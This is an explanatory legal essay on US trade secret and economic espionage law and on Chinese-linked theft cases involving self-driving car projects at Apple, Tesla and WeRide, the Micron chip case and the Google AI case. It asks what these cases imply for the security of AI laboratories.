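# Chinese-linked trade secret cases in self-driving cars and memory chips as precedents for AI

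## The law on stolen trade secrets, and what the cases are cited to show

Since 2018, American prosecutors and companies have brought cases accusing engineers and firms of taking trade secrets about self-driving cars and memory chips for Chinese companies. People who worry about the security of AI laboratories cite such thefts to predict that what happened to Apple's car project, or to the Idaho memory-chip maker Micron, will happen to the companies that build the most capable AI. The strength of that prediction depends on what the cases established, which is less than the first announcements suggested.

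A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, the state-owned Chinese chip maker in the Micron case, in February 2024. In August 2026 another judge threw out Linwei Ding's convictions for economic espionage but left his convictions for theft. Ding, a former Google engineer, was the first person to stand trial over stolen AI secrets. His jury heard the same evidence on both sets of charges, and the outcomes differed because the law words the two offenses differently.

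### The Economic Espionage Act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of the federal criminal code) and economic espionage (section 1831). Both crimes involve a trade secret. Federal judges in California, where prosecutors brought the Apple, Micron and Google cases, can draw on model jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Under one of these instructions, *Trade Secret—Defined*, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known to people who could profit from it, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because it is secret. The information can take almost any form, including source code, a manufacturing process, or a new combination of public facts.

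The law sets a modest standard when it asks a company to take "reasonable" measures to protect a secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, cites a case over Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines in which a fence, a checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs were enough. The court added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from workers who need to use them. A software company that lets hundreds of engineers read its code can therefore still have a trade secret in that code.

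It is harder to distinguish a secret from a skill. Skills learned on the job belong to the employee, but a memorised fact can still be the company's secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that a person can steal a secret by memory alone. The department also advises prosecutors that physical evidence of copying helps, since the accused may otherwise answer that "great minds think alike".

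For theft of trade secrets, the Ninth Circuit's *Theft of Trade Secrets* has the jury decide whether:

- the accused intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner;
- the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or one intended for it;
- the accused intended or knew that the owner would be injured;
- the accused knowingly took, copied or sent the secret without authorisation, or received it knowing that it was stolen.

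Most of what prosecutors must prove concerns the accused's state of mind. They need not show that anyone profited or that the owner lost money. Courts disagree on how much the accused must know about the information. Some require only that the accused knew it belonged to the company, while others require proof that the accused knew it had the general features of a trade secret. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as the completed crime, and for those charges the information need not be a trade secret, provided the accused reasonably believed that it was.

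An appeals court read the original wording of the commerce requirement to cover only secrets tied to something the owner sold or meant to sell, and in 2012 Congress extended the law to secrets tied to products and services *used* in commerce. The change matters to AI companies, which keep much of their most valuable software in-house.

Economic espionage drops several of these requirements. Prosecutors need not show an intent to injure the owner or any tie to commerce, and the benefit need not be economic, since a reputational, strategic or tactical one is enough. They must instead show that the accused intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage* defines an instrumentality as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, and an agent as a foreign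 government's officer, employee or other representative. An ordinary private company does not qualify, though the Congressional Research Service cautions that a casual reader might think any foreign entity does.

Suppose an engineer at a Californian self-driving company copies the source code of its lane-planning program to a personal drive, resigns, and joins a car maker in Guangzhou. There is no crime if the engineer forgot the file was on the drive. If the engineer means to use the code in the new job and knows that this will harm the old employer, it is theft of trade secrets, whether the new job is in Guangzhou or Detroit.

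If the provincial government owns most of the car maker and the engineer knows it, copying the same file becomes economic espionage, because the engineer knows that a foreign instrumentality will benefit.

Intent to help the Chinese state is harder to judge when the company is a private car maker and the engineer's slides for investors praise Beijing's industrial plans. The praise might be evidence of that intent, or it might be how people raise money in China. Prosecutors relied partly on this sort of material in the case against Ding.

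The maximum penalties, for each count, are:

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Prison, for a person | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine, for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Fine, for a company | $5 million, or three times the value of the secret to the company, whichever is greater | $10 million, or three times the value of the secret to the company, whichever is greater |

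Before trial, The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, put Ding's maximum possible sentence at 175 years, which is 15 years for each of seven counts and 10 years for each of seven others. Under a general rule for federal crimes, a fine can also rise to twice the gain or loss from the offence. The Justice Department (2024) notes in its guidance on fines that this rule does not apply if working out the amount would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

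The newest part of the scheme is the value-based fine for companies, which Congress added for economic espionage in 2013 and for theft in 2016. Before those changes, the maximum fines in both sections were flat sums. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section and the neighbouring theft section, a secret's value includes the research, design and other costs the company avoided by not having to reproduce it. If the Guangzhou car maker saved $100 million of development work, it could face a fine of $300 million. The value is based on what the recipient gained rather than what the owner lost, so prosecutors who want the larger fine have to show what the secret was worth to a company whose records may be in China.

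Trade secret theft can lead to civil suits as well as criminal charges. Since 2016, owners have been able to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and can win court orders and damages, which are doubled in some cases. The criminal law also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone commits an act that furthers the crime inside the United States.

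### The China Initiative

The China Initiative was a Justice Department programme that gave priority to prosecuting theft for China. It added no new crimes. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced it on 1 November 2018 while unsealing the Micron indictment, Lawfare reported. The Justice Department's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals. The first is to find the most important trade secret cases and give them enough investigators. The second is to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and defence firms whom China might draw into passing on technology.

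The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said the programme was "not the right approach" after civil rights groups had complained of a climate of fear among Asian Americans (WFDD, 2022). Prosecutions continued without the label. *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports claims by immigration lawyers and activists that the Trump administration has stepped up its targeting of Chinese researchers.

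### What an AI laboratory has to steal

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable yet built. The companies that make these models hold several kinds of secrets, and trade secret law fits some better than others.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds them and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that the largest single training runs of 2024 cost as much as $400 million. Under the formula for company fines, a firm that avoided that cost could owe $1.2 billion. Weights are files, so taking them means copying them, which gives a prosecutor a specific act to cite.

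Infrastructure designs are closer to the specifications, diagrams and source code that the car and chip engineers handled. Ding's files were of this kind. According to The Cipher Brief, they covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train or run a model better, are hard to classify as either trade secrets or an employee's skills because an insight may be short enough to memorize. Mahmood quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million.

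Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, needs no insider. Mahmood calls it the highest-profile Chinese method. The car and chip cases offer little guidance on it, because nobody in them learned a secret by buying and querying the product.

### What commentators infer from the cases

Documents on AI security that name the Apple or Micron cases are hard to find. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites only the Google case. The Cipher Brief relies on the Google case and the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and Mahmood pairs Google with an aviation spying case. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report on Chinese economic espionage for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, uses cases involving General Electric, Coca-Cola and DuPont. Freethink's *Is this the biggest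 industrial espionage campaign in history?* covers the Micron case at length, but it is about chips and draws no lesson for AI laboratories. Writers on AI security therefore mostly rely on a general pattern that includes the car and chip cases, rather than on those cases individually.

Writers cite the cases first as evidence that China's industry wants such secrets and will take them. Mahmood starts with Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited people inside American and French aviation companies from roughly 2013 to 2018. A federal jury convicted him in 2021. Similar campaigns against AI companies, Mahmood writes, are "no doubt underway", and Ding's is one that came to light. Xu's case is good evidence that the Chinese state seeks industrial secrets, because Xu worked for it.

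Ding's case is much weaker evidence of Chinese government involvement. Mahmood wrote that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but that was in April 2026, four months before the judge threw out the economic espionage counts. At the start of the case, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in Nover's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets* that it was unclear whether the Chinese government was directly involved.

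Freethink gives a more specific reason to expect theft. Beijing put $5 billion into Fujian Jinhua, but the company still lacked people who could make advanced memory chips. It turned to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. On this argument, the shortage of know-how gave Fujian Jinhua a motive for theft, whether or not a court finds the company guilty.

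Commentators also cite the cases to show the danger from insiders, whom Tromblay calls "the most damaging vector." Tromblay distinguishes employees who leave with documents, those who stay for years and keep passing them on, and those who give outsiders access, for instance by planting malware. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and then Boeing, had more than 250,000 pages in and under his house when the FBI searched it in 2006. Xiaorong You, at Coca-Cola, photographed her screen to get round the company's security software. Mahmood argues that an AI laboratory's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher.

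I would not rely too heavily on these proportions, because courts see only the thefts that someone noticed and could attribute to a person within the law's reach.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Freethink that most hacking goes unnoticed. Bill Hannas of Georgetown University, a former CIA expert, told Nover that known thefts for China's benefit number in the hundreds, compared with tens of thousands of cases in which American technology reached China by unknown or obscured means. Employees who steal from their companies are easier to catch than hackers working from China.

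The remaining dispute is over whether prosecution helps. When the Justice Department charged Ding in March 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco promised to "relentlessly pursue" people who siphon off AI technology, suggesting she saw prosecution as a deterrent. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that such cases are "fundamentally reactive" because they catch spies who are already inside, and he wants military-grade security for the riskiest models. Tromblay also wants Washington to put preemption ahead of investigation.

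Tromblay's own examples show how slow the reaction can be. Hao Zhang, who took wireless-chip secrets from his employer Skyworks, left the company in 2009. American agents arrested him in 2015, only because he flew back into the country, and he was convicted in 2020. Freethink draws a similar lesson from Fujian Jinhua's acquittal, that Chinese companies are hard to hold to account even after a partner has pleaded guilty and implicated them. But these cases don't measure deterrence, because engineers who considered stealing files and decided against it don't appear in court records.

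## Apple and Xiaolang Zhang, 2018 to 2024

In the last days of April 2018, Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, copied confidential files to his wife's laptop and then resigned to join Xpeng, an electric-car maker based in Guangzhou. He admitted the copying to Apple within days and pleaded guilty four years later. It is much less clear what he meant to do with the files, or whether anyone at Xpeng ever saw them.

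Most of the public detail comes from *Criminal Complaint* (2018), a statement that FBI agent Proudfoot swore to justify the arrest. Agents write such statements to show probable cause, not to prove guilt, and Proudfoot relied largely on what Apple's investigators had found. The case never went to trial, so no defence lawyer questioned that account before a jury.

### Apple's car project

Apple's car project, code-named Titan, was about ten years old when Zhang's case ended, and its size and scope had shifted, according to InsideHook's *Apple Self-Driving Industrial Espionage Case Ends in Sentencing*. Laursen's *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets* reported in January 2019 that Apple had recently cut some 200 people from the project. Apple had no car on sale, but the law on trade secret theft does not require one.

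To learn about the project, an Apple employee needed a sponsor already on it, a written business reason and an administrator's approval. By 2018, about 5,000 of Apple's roughly 135,000 full-time employees had been approved, and about 2,700 could open at least one of the project's confidential databases.

Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 and designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. As a full-time member of the project, he could use the databases without requesting access. He had signed an agreement not to transfer Apple's intellectual property without its consent. Two days after he started, he attended a secrecy training session that covered, among other things, the rule that family members should not have access to information about the project.

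### The resignation and the arrest

Zhang took paternity leave from 1 to 28 April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he met his supervisor and resigned. He said he wanted to move back to China to be near his mother, who was in poor health. Later in the meeting he said he was going to work for Xpeng. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's product security staff, who took back two iPhones and a MacBook and cut off his access.

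Nothing in Proudfoot's account suggests that Apple had noticed anything wrong before that meeting. Apple's investigators did not review the logs until the next day. They showed that Zhang had generated 581 rows of activity on one database on 28 April, compared with 610 in the whole of the previous month. On another database, which held technical documents, he had generated 3,390 rows over 28 and 29 April, more than twice his total for the nine months to the end of March. Security cameras had also recorded him on campus on the night of Saturday 28 April, while he was on leave. He entered the hardware and software labs and left within an hour with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

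Apple interviewed Zhang again on 2 May. He denied having been on campus until the interviewers told him they knew he had been there. He then admitted taking data from the databases and sending it to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. He also admitted removing two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware lab. He left and came back in less than an hour with the laptop, the boards and the server.

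Zhang said he took the hardware because he thought it might help him in another job at Apple, and he had been negotiating a transfer to a different research programme before his leave. He said he took the data because he was interested in "platforms" and meant to study it on his own. The first explanation at least fits the timing, since by his account he removed the boards and the server before his leave began. The second is harder to believe because the burst of downloading came on the weekend before he resigned. When FBI agents searched his home on 27 June, he told them he had moved the files because he would have to hand in his Apple laptop and wanted access to them later.

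On 7 July the FBI learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to travel alone from San Jose to Beijing and on to Hangzhou. Agents arrested him at San Jose airport after he had passed through security. The evidence that he was fleeing to his new employer is weaker than the usual short account suggests, as in *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022). His ticket was a round trip, and Xpeng's headquarters are in Guangzhou, about a thousand kilometres from Hangzhou. He could easily have skipped the return flight, though, so the ticket doesn't show that he meant to come back.

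A magistrate judge released Zhang on 10 July 2018, after a few days in custody, on a $300,000 bond with GPS monitoring, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). The monitoring was still in dispute in December 2019. By then prosecutors had charged a second Apple engineer, and Apple told the court it had "deep concerns" that both men would leave for China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple has 'deep concerns' that ex-employees accused of stealing trade secrets*. A prosecutor added that extradition would be difficult "if not impossible", 9to5Mac reported. Daniel Olmos, the lawyer for both men, replied that they had family reasons to visit China and had complied with their release conditions. Zhang did stay, and was in court for his plea in 2022 and his sentencing in 2024.

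### The data, the hardware and the one charged file

Zhang took a large quantity of data, some laboratory hardware, and a 25-page document, but only the document led to a charge. News reports tend to conflate the three.

Hearing gives the usual figure for the data, 24 gigabytes, as the amount of "highly problematic" material on the laptop. Proudfoot's statement does not contain that figure. It describes a folder named "RECENT" with about 40 gigabytes in it, and gives an estimate from Apple's forensic team that about 60 percent of the data on the laptop was "highly problematic". The 24 gigabytes is probably 60 percent of 40. But the 60 percent applied to the whole laptop, not to that folder, and Apple had not finished its review, so the true amount could be larger or smaller. "Highly problematic" was also Apple's phrase, and it could cover files that are not trade secrets.

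Press accounts make a different mistake about the hardware. The cameras recorded Zhang with a keyboard, cables and a box. He admitted taking the circuit boards and the server, but Hearing reports that the cameras caught him with them. Nobody has said publicly what was in the box.

The charge concerned a PDF of electrical schematics for one of the circuit boards in the project's computing infrastructure. The file was marked as Apple's property, with a warning not to copy it, and only employees with clearance for the project could open it.

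A later case from the same US Attorney's office best suggests why prosecutors would charge one file out of so many. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, downloaded more than 14,000 files while he was negotiating with Uber. Prosecutors charged him over 33 of them, with one count per file. *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) explains that they then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that every one of the 33 met the definition of a trade secret, and that they expected a long dispute between expert witnesses. Levandowski instead pleaded guilty to a single count, over a 61-page spreadsheet that tracked the team's goals and technical problems.

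So each extra file charged gives prosecutors more to prove and the defence more to contest. It adds little to the likely punishment, since one count already allows ten years in prison, far more than first offenders of this kind get. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that a sentencing judge may also consider uncharged acts, which prosecutors generally have to prove only on the balance of probabilities.

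Zhang's schematic was a sensible choice on this reasoning, because its ownership notice and restricted access were strong evidence that Apple had protected it. Time was also short. The FBI had only a sample of Apple's files when Zhang bought his ticket, and one good document was enough to arrest him. The boards and the server would have been harder to charge as trade secrets, because prosecutors would have had to show what secret information the hardware embodied, and Zhang had already returned it.

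### The guilty plea and the sentence

A grand jury indicted Zhang on 12 July 2018, and he pleaded not guilty. On 22 August 2022 he changed his plea to guilty on the one count of theft of trade secrets, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022). Judge Edward Davila kept the plea agreement sealed, so the facts Zhang admitted in it are not public.

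By pleading guilty, Zhang admitted that he meant the schematic to benefit someone other than Apple, but not necessarily Xpeng. An engineer who keeps a schematic to do better in his next job can meet the same test, so the conviction does not show that Xpeng asked for or received the document.

Davila held the sentencing hearing on 5 February 2024. It lasted 36 minutes, and the same court's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) give the result:

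- 120 days in prison;
- three years of supervised release;
- $146,984 in restitution, an amount the two sides had agreed;
- no fine.

The final judgment followed on 13 February, and Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024) also gives 120 days. Some outlets wrongly reported six months. Hypebeast's *Apple Engineer Sentenced to 6 Months in Prison* has the wrong figure in its headline and the right one in its text, but the text also calls the restitution a fine. Davila let Zhang remain free until 19 June and recommended a minimum-security camp near San Jose, where his family lived. Davila also proposed that Zhang get the chance to teach maths to other inmates, according to The Star's *Ex-Apple engineer sentenced to four months for trade secrets theft* (2024).

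Prosecutors had asked for a one-year sentence for Zhang, arguing that prison would deter other Silicon Valley employees, according to the case summaries in Law360's *USA v. Zhang*. He received a third of that, about a thirtieth of the maximum. Prosecutors had asked for 27 months for Levandowski.

Part of the explanation is that Zhang helped the government. Federal sentencing guidelines assign each offence a numbered level, which corresponds to a range of months. Davila granted the prosecutors' motion to lower Zhang's level by two under section 5K1.1, which applies when the government states that a defendant has given substantial help in investigating or prosecuting another person (US Sentencing Commission, *Substantial Assistance to Authorities*, 2013). The minutes do not name that person, who was not necessarily someone at Xpeng, since no charges against Xpeng followed.

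Davila also granted a variance, a sentence outside the guideline range that a judge may choose after weighing the offence and the offender. If the request for a year already allowed for Zhang's help, as such requests usually do, the variance accounts for the drop from a year to four months. The minutes contain no reason for the variance. InsideHook attributed the short term to the non-violent offence and Zhang's clean record. In the minutes, those are reasons for choosing a minimum-security camp, though they may well have influenced the length too.

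Zhang's restitution of $146,984 is a poor guide to what the schematic was worth. It may cover what Apple spent helping the investigation, though the minutes contain no breakdown. In Levandowski's case, the agreed restitution of about $756,000 covered what Google and its self-driving company Waymo had spent helping the investigation.

### Xpeng's response, and whether it used the material

Prosecutors never charged Zhang with economic espionage, and they never charged Xpeng at all. Proudfoot's statement contains no allegation that any government directed Zhang or stood to benefit. Xpeng was a start-up whose investors included Alibaba, Foxconn and IDG Capital, so prosecutors would have struggled to argue a state link from its ownership. Zhang's arrest also came four months before the Justice Department announced the China Initiative, so his case is a poor example of what that programme produced.

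Xpeng responded on 11 July 2018, the Wednesday after the arrest. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese Employer Cooperating in FBI Investigation of Ex-Apple Worker* (2018), the company said that Zhang started work there at the beginning of May, and that its records showed no report from him of anything sensitive. On the day he started, it said, he had signed an agreement covering intellectual property. It said it had learned of the investigation on 27 June, the day of the FBI search, and had sealed his computer and office equipment. Its American subsidiary, XMotors, said that it had dismissed him and that there was "no indication" he had passed on sensitive information from Apple, according to The Asian Age's *XMotors*.

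After the guilty plea in 2022, Xpeng went further, denying any connection with the case and saying it had "not been involved in the follow-up investigation" (Pandaily, *XPeng Denies Links to Ex-Apple Engineer Charged With IP Theft*). This is difficult to reconcile with its position in 2020, when XMotors objected to handing over confidential documents that it had already produced for a criminal investigation of a former employee (Moloughney 2020, *XPeng Files Motion To Quash, Responds To Tesla's 'Overreach'*). Supplying those documents is no sign of guilt, but it does connect the company with the case. Perhaps Xpeng meant only that investigators had not contacted it again after 2018.

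No public evidence shows that Xpeng used Apple's material. Zhang AirDropped the files to the laptop on 29 and 30 April and gave the laptop to Apple on 2 May, at about the time he started at Xpeng. Unless he had made other copies, he had only about three days to pass the files on, and he told Apple that he had not forwarded anything.

Zhang kept more than the laptop, and he may have had other copies. At sentencing he forfeited property including two hard drives, an "Apple confidential packet" and confidential documents from the Titan project. He also forfeited proprietary documents belonging to two chip companies, Marvell and TSMC, which the single count against him did not cover. The minutes list these items but not how he got them or whether anyone else had seen them.

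Only Tesla made a serious attempt to find out more. It was suing another engineer who had moved to Xpeng, and it wanted to show a pattern. Tesla cited a text message in which someone guessed that Zhang and Xpeng had agreed on a price for the documents beforehand. According to TechNode (2020), Tesla attributed the message to the engineer it was suing, but Xpeng produced a certified translation in which a friend had sent it to him and he had rebuked the friend. Either way, the sender was guessing in response to news of the arrest.

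In *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao* (N.D. Cal. 2020), Tesla also demanded the documents that XMotors had given to the grand jury investigating Zhang. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, calling their relevance to Tesla's claims "speculative and tenuous". He also noted the risk to the ongoing prosecution and upheld Zhang's right not to incriminate himself. He did order XMotors to produce its self-driving source code as evidence about Tesla's software, but that code was unlikely to contain an Apple circuit diagram.

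## Other self-driving cases: two Apple engineers, Tesla and WeRide

Zhang was the first of three engineers on Apple's car project whom American prosecutors accused of theft, and the only one convicted so far. The second has pleaded not guilty, and the third is in China. Tesla and WeRide, a self-driving start-up, brought civil suits against their former staff. Those suits dealt with whether the new employer used what the engineer took, a question prosecutors never had to answer in Zhang's case.

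### Jizhong Chen

Chen, an electrical engineer, joined Apple's project in June 2018, a month before the FBI arrested Zhang. According to the allegations against him, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in a secure work area in January 2019, six months after that arrest. Apple's investigators then reportedly found that he had backed up more than 2,000 files to his own computer and hard drive.

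The files included manuals and schematics, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese man Jizhong Chen ‘stole Apple’s future-car secrets for company in China’*. Prosecutors said Chen admitted taking the photographs and making the backups, but had not told Apple he had applied for a job with a Chinese self-driving company. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019).

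Chen said the files were "insurance" because he feared that Apple would dismiss him. Keeping secrets for his own benefit can still be theft. But an engineer who only wanted files to use in a dispute with Apple could deny that he intended to harm the company or knew that he would, so the job application and the plane ticket are important evidence.

MacRumors (2019) reported that Chen also had classified files on the Patriot missile programme from Raytheon, his previous employer. He may have been collecting material for a purpose, or he may have kept his work files whenever he changed jobs. Zhang also had documents from other companies. The lawyer for both men said that neither had shared Apple's material with a third party, but a theft charge doesn't require sharing.

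According to the complaint against Chen, as Caixin Global (2019) reported it, about 1,200 people worked directly on the project. Six months earlier, about 2,700 people had access to at least one of its confidential databases, even though Apple is known for secrecy.

The case has moved slowly. Chen still had no trial date in August 2022 (Fortune, 2022), and the case was still pending when Zhang was sentenced in 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*. A Taiwanese report from 29 November 2026, almost eight years after Chen's arrest, mentions his not-guilty plea but no outcome (林, 2026, *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案*).

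### Weibao Wang

Wang joined Apple in March 2016 and worked on software that sped up the labelling of real-world objects in the project's data. The job gave him "broad access" to the project's databases, according to MacRumors' *Another Former Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Car Secrets for China* (2023). In November 2017, prosecutors allege, he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company also developing self-driving cars. Prosecutors identify the company only as "Company One" in the indictment, Verdict reported. Wang stayed at Apple into 2018.

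He faces six counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets. *Ex-Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Self-Driving Technology* (Hope, 2023) lists some of the items, including Apple's "entire autonomy source code", the system's architecture, and the programs that decided how the car should behave and move. This is a far larger alleged loss than Zhang's 25-page schematic. A competitor could also run or adapt source code, whereas a schematic of one circuit board is useful mainly for building a similar board.

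When agents searched Wang's home in Mountain View in 2018, they found large amounts of Apple data. He told them he had no plans to travel. The same day, he bought a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Guangzhou and left within hours of the search, according to Quartz. Agents also searched Zhang's home that year, but he waited ten days before heading for the airport, and by then the FBI was ready to arrest him.

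A grand jury indicted Wang on 11 April 2023 (*United States of America v. Weibao Wang*, 2023), and the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges on 16 May. 林 reports that he is still in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so he is unlikely to stand trial unless he leaves the country.

The indictment still allows American agents to arrest Wang if he returns, as they did with Hao Zhang, the wireless-chip engineer who flew back six years after leaving his employer. It also keeps the charges from expiring. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, and Wang had left Apple in 2018. Time spent as a fugitive may not count towards the five years, but prosecutors who indict in time don't have to rely on that.

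The government also used Wang's case for publicity, presenting it as one of five flagship cases for its new Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments to keep sensitive technology from hostile states. Foley & Lardner's *USA v. Wang* (2023) took this as a sign that the government saw self-driving technology as a matter of national security. But all six counts are for theft, which doesn't require a foreign government's involvement, and prosecutors neither named nor charged the company that hired him. MacRumors stated that he relayed Apple's information to China, but prosecutors don't have to prove that to convict him on those charges.

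No defence lawyer has tested the evidence, and none will while Wang stays away. The files were about five years old when prosecutors announced the charges. Nine months after the announcement, on 27 February 2024, Apple told its staff it was ending the car project.

### Tesla v. Guangzhi Cao

Cao worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Before he left, he uploaded some 300,000 files and directories, including Autopilot source code, to his personal iCloud account, according to Pandaily's *Tesla Settles Two-year IP Dispute with Former Engineer Cao Guangzhi*. He resigned in January 2019 and joined XMotors, the American arm of Xpeng, the company that had hired Zhang. Tesla sued him that March, according to a Steptoe case study for employers. Tesla accused him of trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract and breach of his duty of loyalty.

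Cao admitted the uploads from the start but denied doing anything wrong with them. Tesla sued only Cao, not Xpeng, although much of the two-year case was about getting evidence from Xpeng, including the source code that Judge Chhabria ordered XMotors to produce.

The two sides settled in April 2021. Cao apologised to Tesla, admitted copying the code to his own account and keeping it after he left, and agreed to pay Tesla a confidential sum. Daniel Ren, writing in the South China Morning Post, called the payment a token one. Xpeng, which Cao had left by then, said the deal let him "move forward with his career".

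XMotors said Tesla had "failed to show any credible evidence" that XMotors ever possessed Tesla's information from Cao, let alone used it. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* reports that a neutral expert compared the two companies' code and found no Tesla technology in Xpeng's driver-assistance system, after which Tesla moved to settle.

That is the best evidence in any of these cases about what a Chinese company gained, and it suggests the company gained nothing, though it doesn't prove it. A comparison can find copied code and may find lightly rewritten code, but it is much less likely to reveal that an engineer remembered which approaches had failed at Tesla and skipped them. Tesla may have settled because it thought its case was weak, but the terms are confidential, so we can only guess at its reasons.

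### WeRide v. Kun Huang and AllRide

Tesla obtained a code comparison. WeRide had to persuade a judge before it could see its rival's code, and it did so by arguing that the rival had progressed too quickly.

WeRide developed self-driving cars for the Chinese market. Jing Wang, a former executive at the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded it with four others in 2017, and its board removed him as chief executive in January 2018. WeRide alleged that he then set up Zhong Zhi Xing, a Chinese competitor with an American affiliate, AllRide. Both sides were start-ups aiming at customers in China, so the case is poor evidence about whether the Chinese state seeks American secrets, but the court's reasoning about copying is useful.

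Kun Huang was WeRide's head of hardware. A colleague told the company that Huang had talked about joining Jing Wang's new company and had encouraged the colleague to come too. On 31 July 2018, Huang and WeRide agreed that he would leave in two weeks. On 7 August he copied 1,192 files from a shared company laptop to a USB drive, deleted files from that laptop, and erased a second laptop that WeRide had issued to him.

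The files on the drive included confidential material, but Huang pointed out that WeRide had found none of its ten claimed trade secrets among them. Those secrets were source code for building detailed maps, locating the car on them, and deciding how the car should act. WeRide could show that Huang had had access to this code and that his downloads had risen before he left, but not that AllRide had it.

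#### How the court inferred copying

On 22 October 2018, ten weeks after Huang's last day, WeRide sent an investigator to an AllRide recruiting event in Nanjing, where AllRide showed a video of its car driving with nobody in the driver's seat. The car steered and braked smoothly, used a detailed map, stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass a slower vehicle. WeRide had spent 18 months and more than $45 million developing its code.

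WeRide asked Judge Edward Davila, who later sentenced Zhang, for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party before trial. It had to show that it would probably win, or at least that it had raised serious questions and stood to suffer much more than the other side. Davila granted the order in March 2019 against Huang and the two companies, relying on four kinds of evidence:

- Huang held a senior technical job at the new company.
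- WeRide's expert, Matthew Walter, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, thought it impossible to develop those abilities independently in ten weeks, even with a fully equipped staff.
- AllRide mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, where WeRide did. Walter thought the position unusual, with no inherent advantage, but WeRide's perception code would be useful only with the radar there.
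- AllRide's other engineers would have known how quickly the work had gone, so the company had reason to know that Huang had brought something with him.

The speed argument depended on AllRide's failure to answer it. The company suggested that development might have begun 19 weeks before the event rather than ten, but gave no evidence, though it presumably knew when its own work had started. Huang said he had joined an existing team, but didn't say how many engineers it had or how long they had been working. Good records might have been enough to defeat the argument.

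Davila at first refused to include Jing Wang in the order because WeRide had not connected him closely enough to the new company. Davila extended the order to him later that year, after WeRide found evidence that Jing Wang controlled AllRide. WeRide also accused the defendants of setting up shell companies to get around the first order, Courthouse News reported.

#### The destroyed evidence

The injunction gave WeRide a chance to inspect AllRide's code, but by then much of the evidence about the code's history was gone. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), AllRide had set its email server in July 2018 to delete every message after 90 days, instead of archiving it after two years. AllRide said it did this to save a few hundred dollars a month. It left the setting on for nearly seven months after the lawsuit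 began and almost three months after Davila ordered it to preserve evidence. It did not tell the court until the night before a hearing in August 2019.

AllRide could recover between 85 and 582 emails from the 15 people whose records mattered most for each month from July 2018 to February 2019, and between 4,116 and 8,328 for each month from March to August 2019. The missing messages included weekly reports from the months when AllRide was preparing the car for the video, in which engineers named the code files they were working on. The company also deleted email accounts used by Jing Wang and his wife, and after the injunction its staff began using a messaging app that could delete messages automatically.

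Huang had to hand over his AllRide laptop by 26 March 2019. WeRide's computer forensics expert, Michael Kunkel, found that Huang had changed more than a thousand of its source code files on 24 and 25 March. Experts for both sides agreed that the code left on the laptop did not work.

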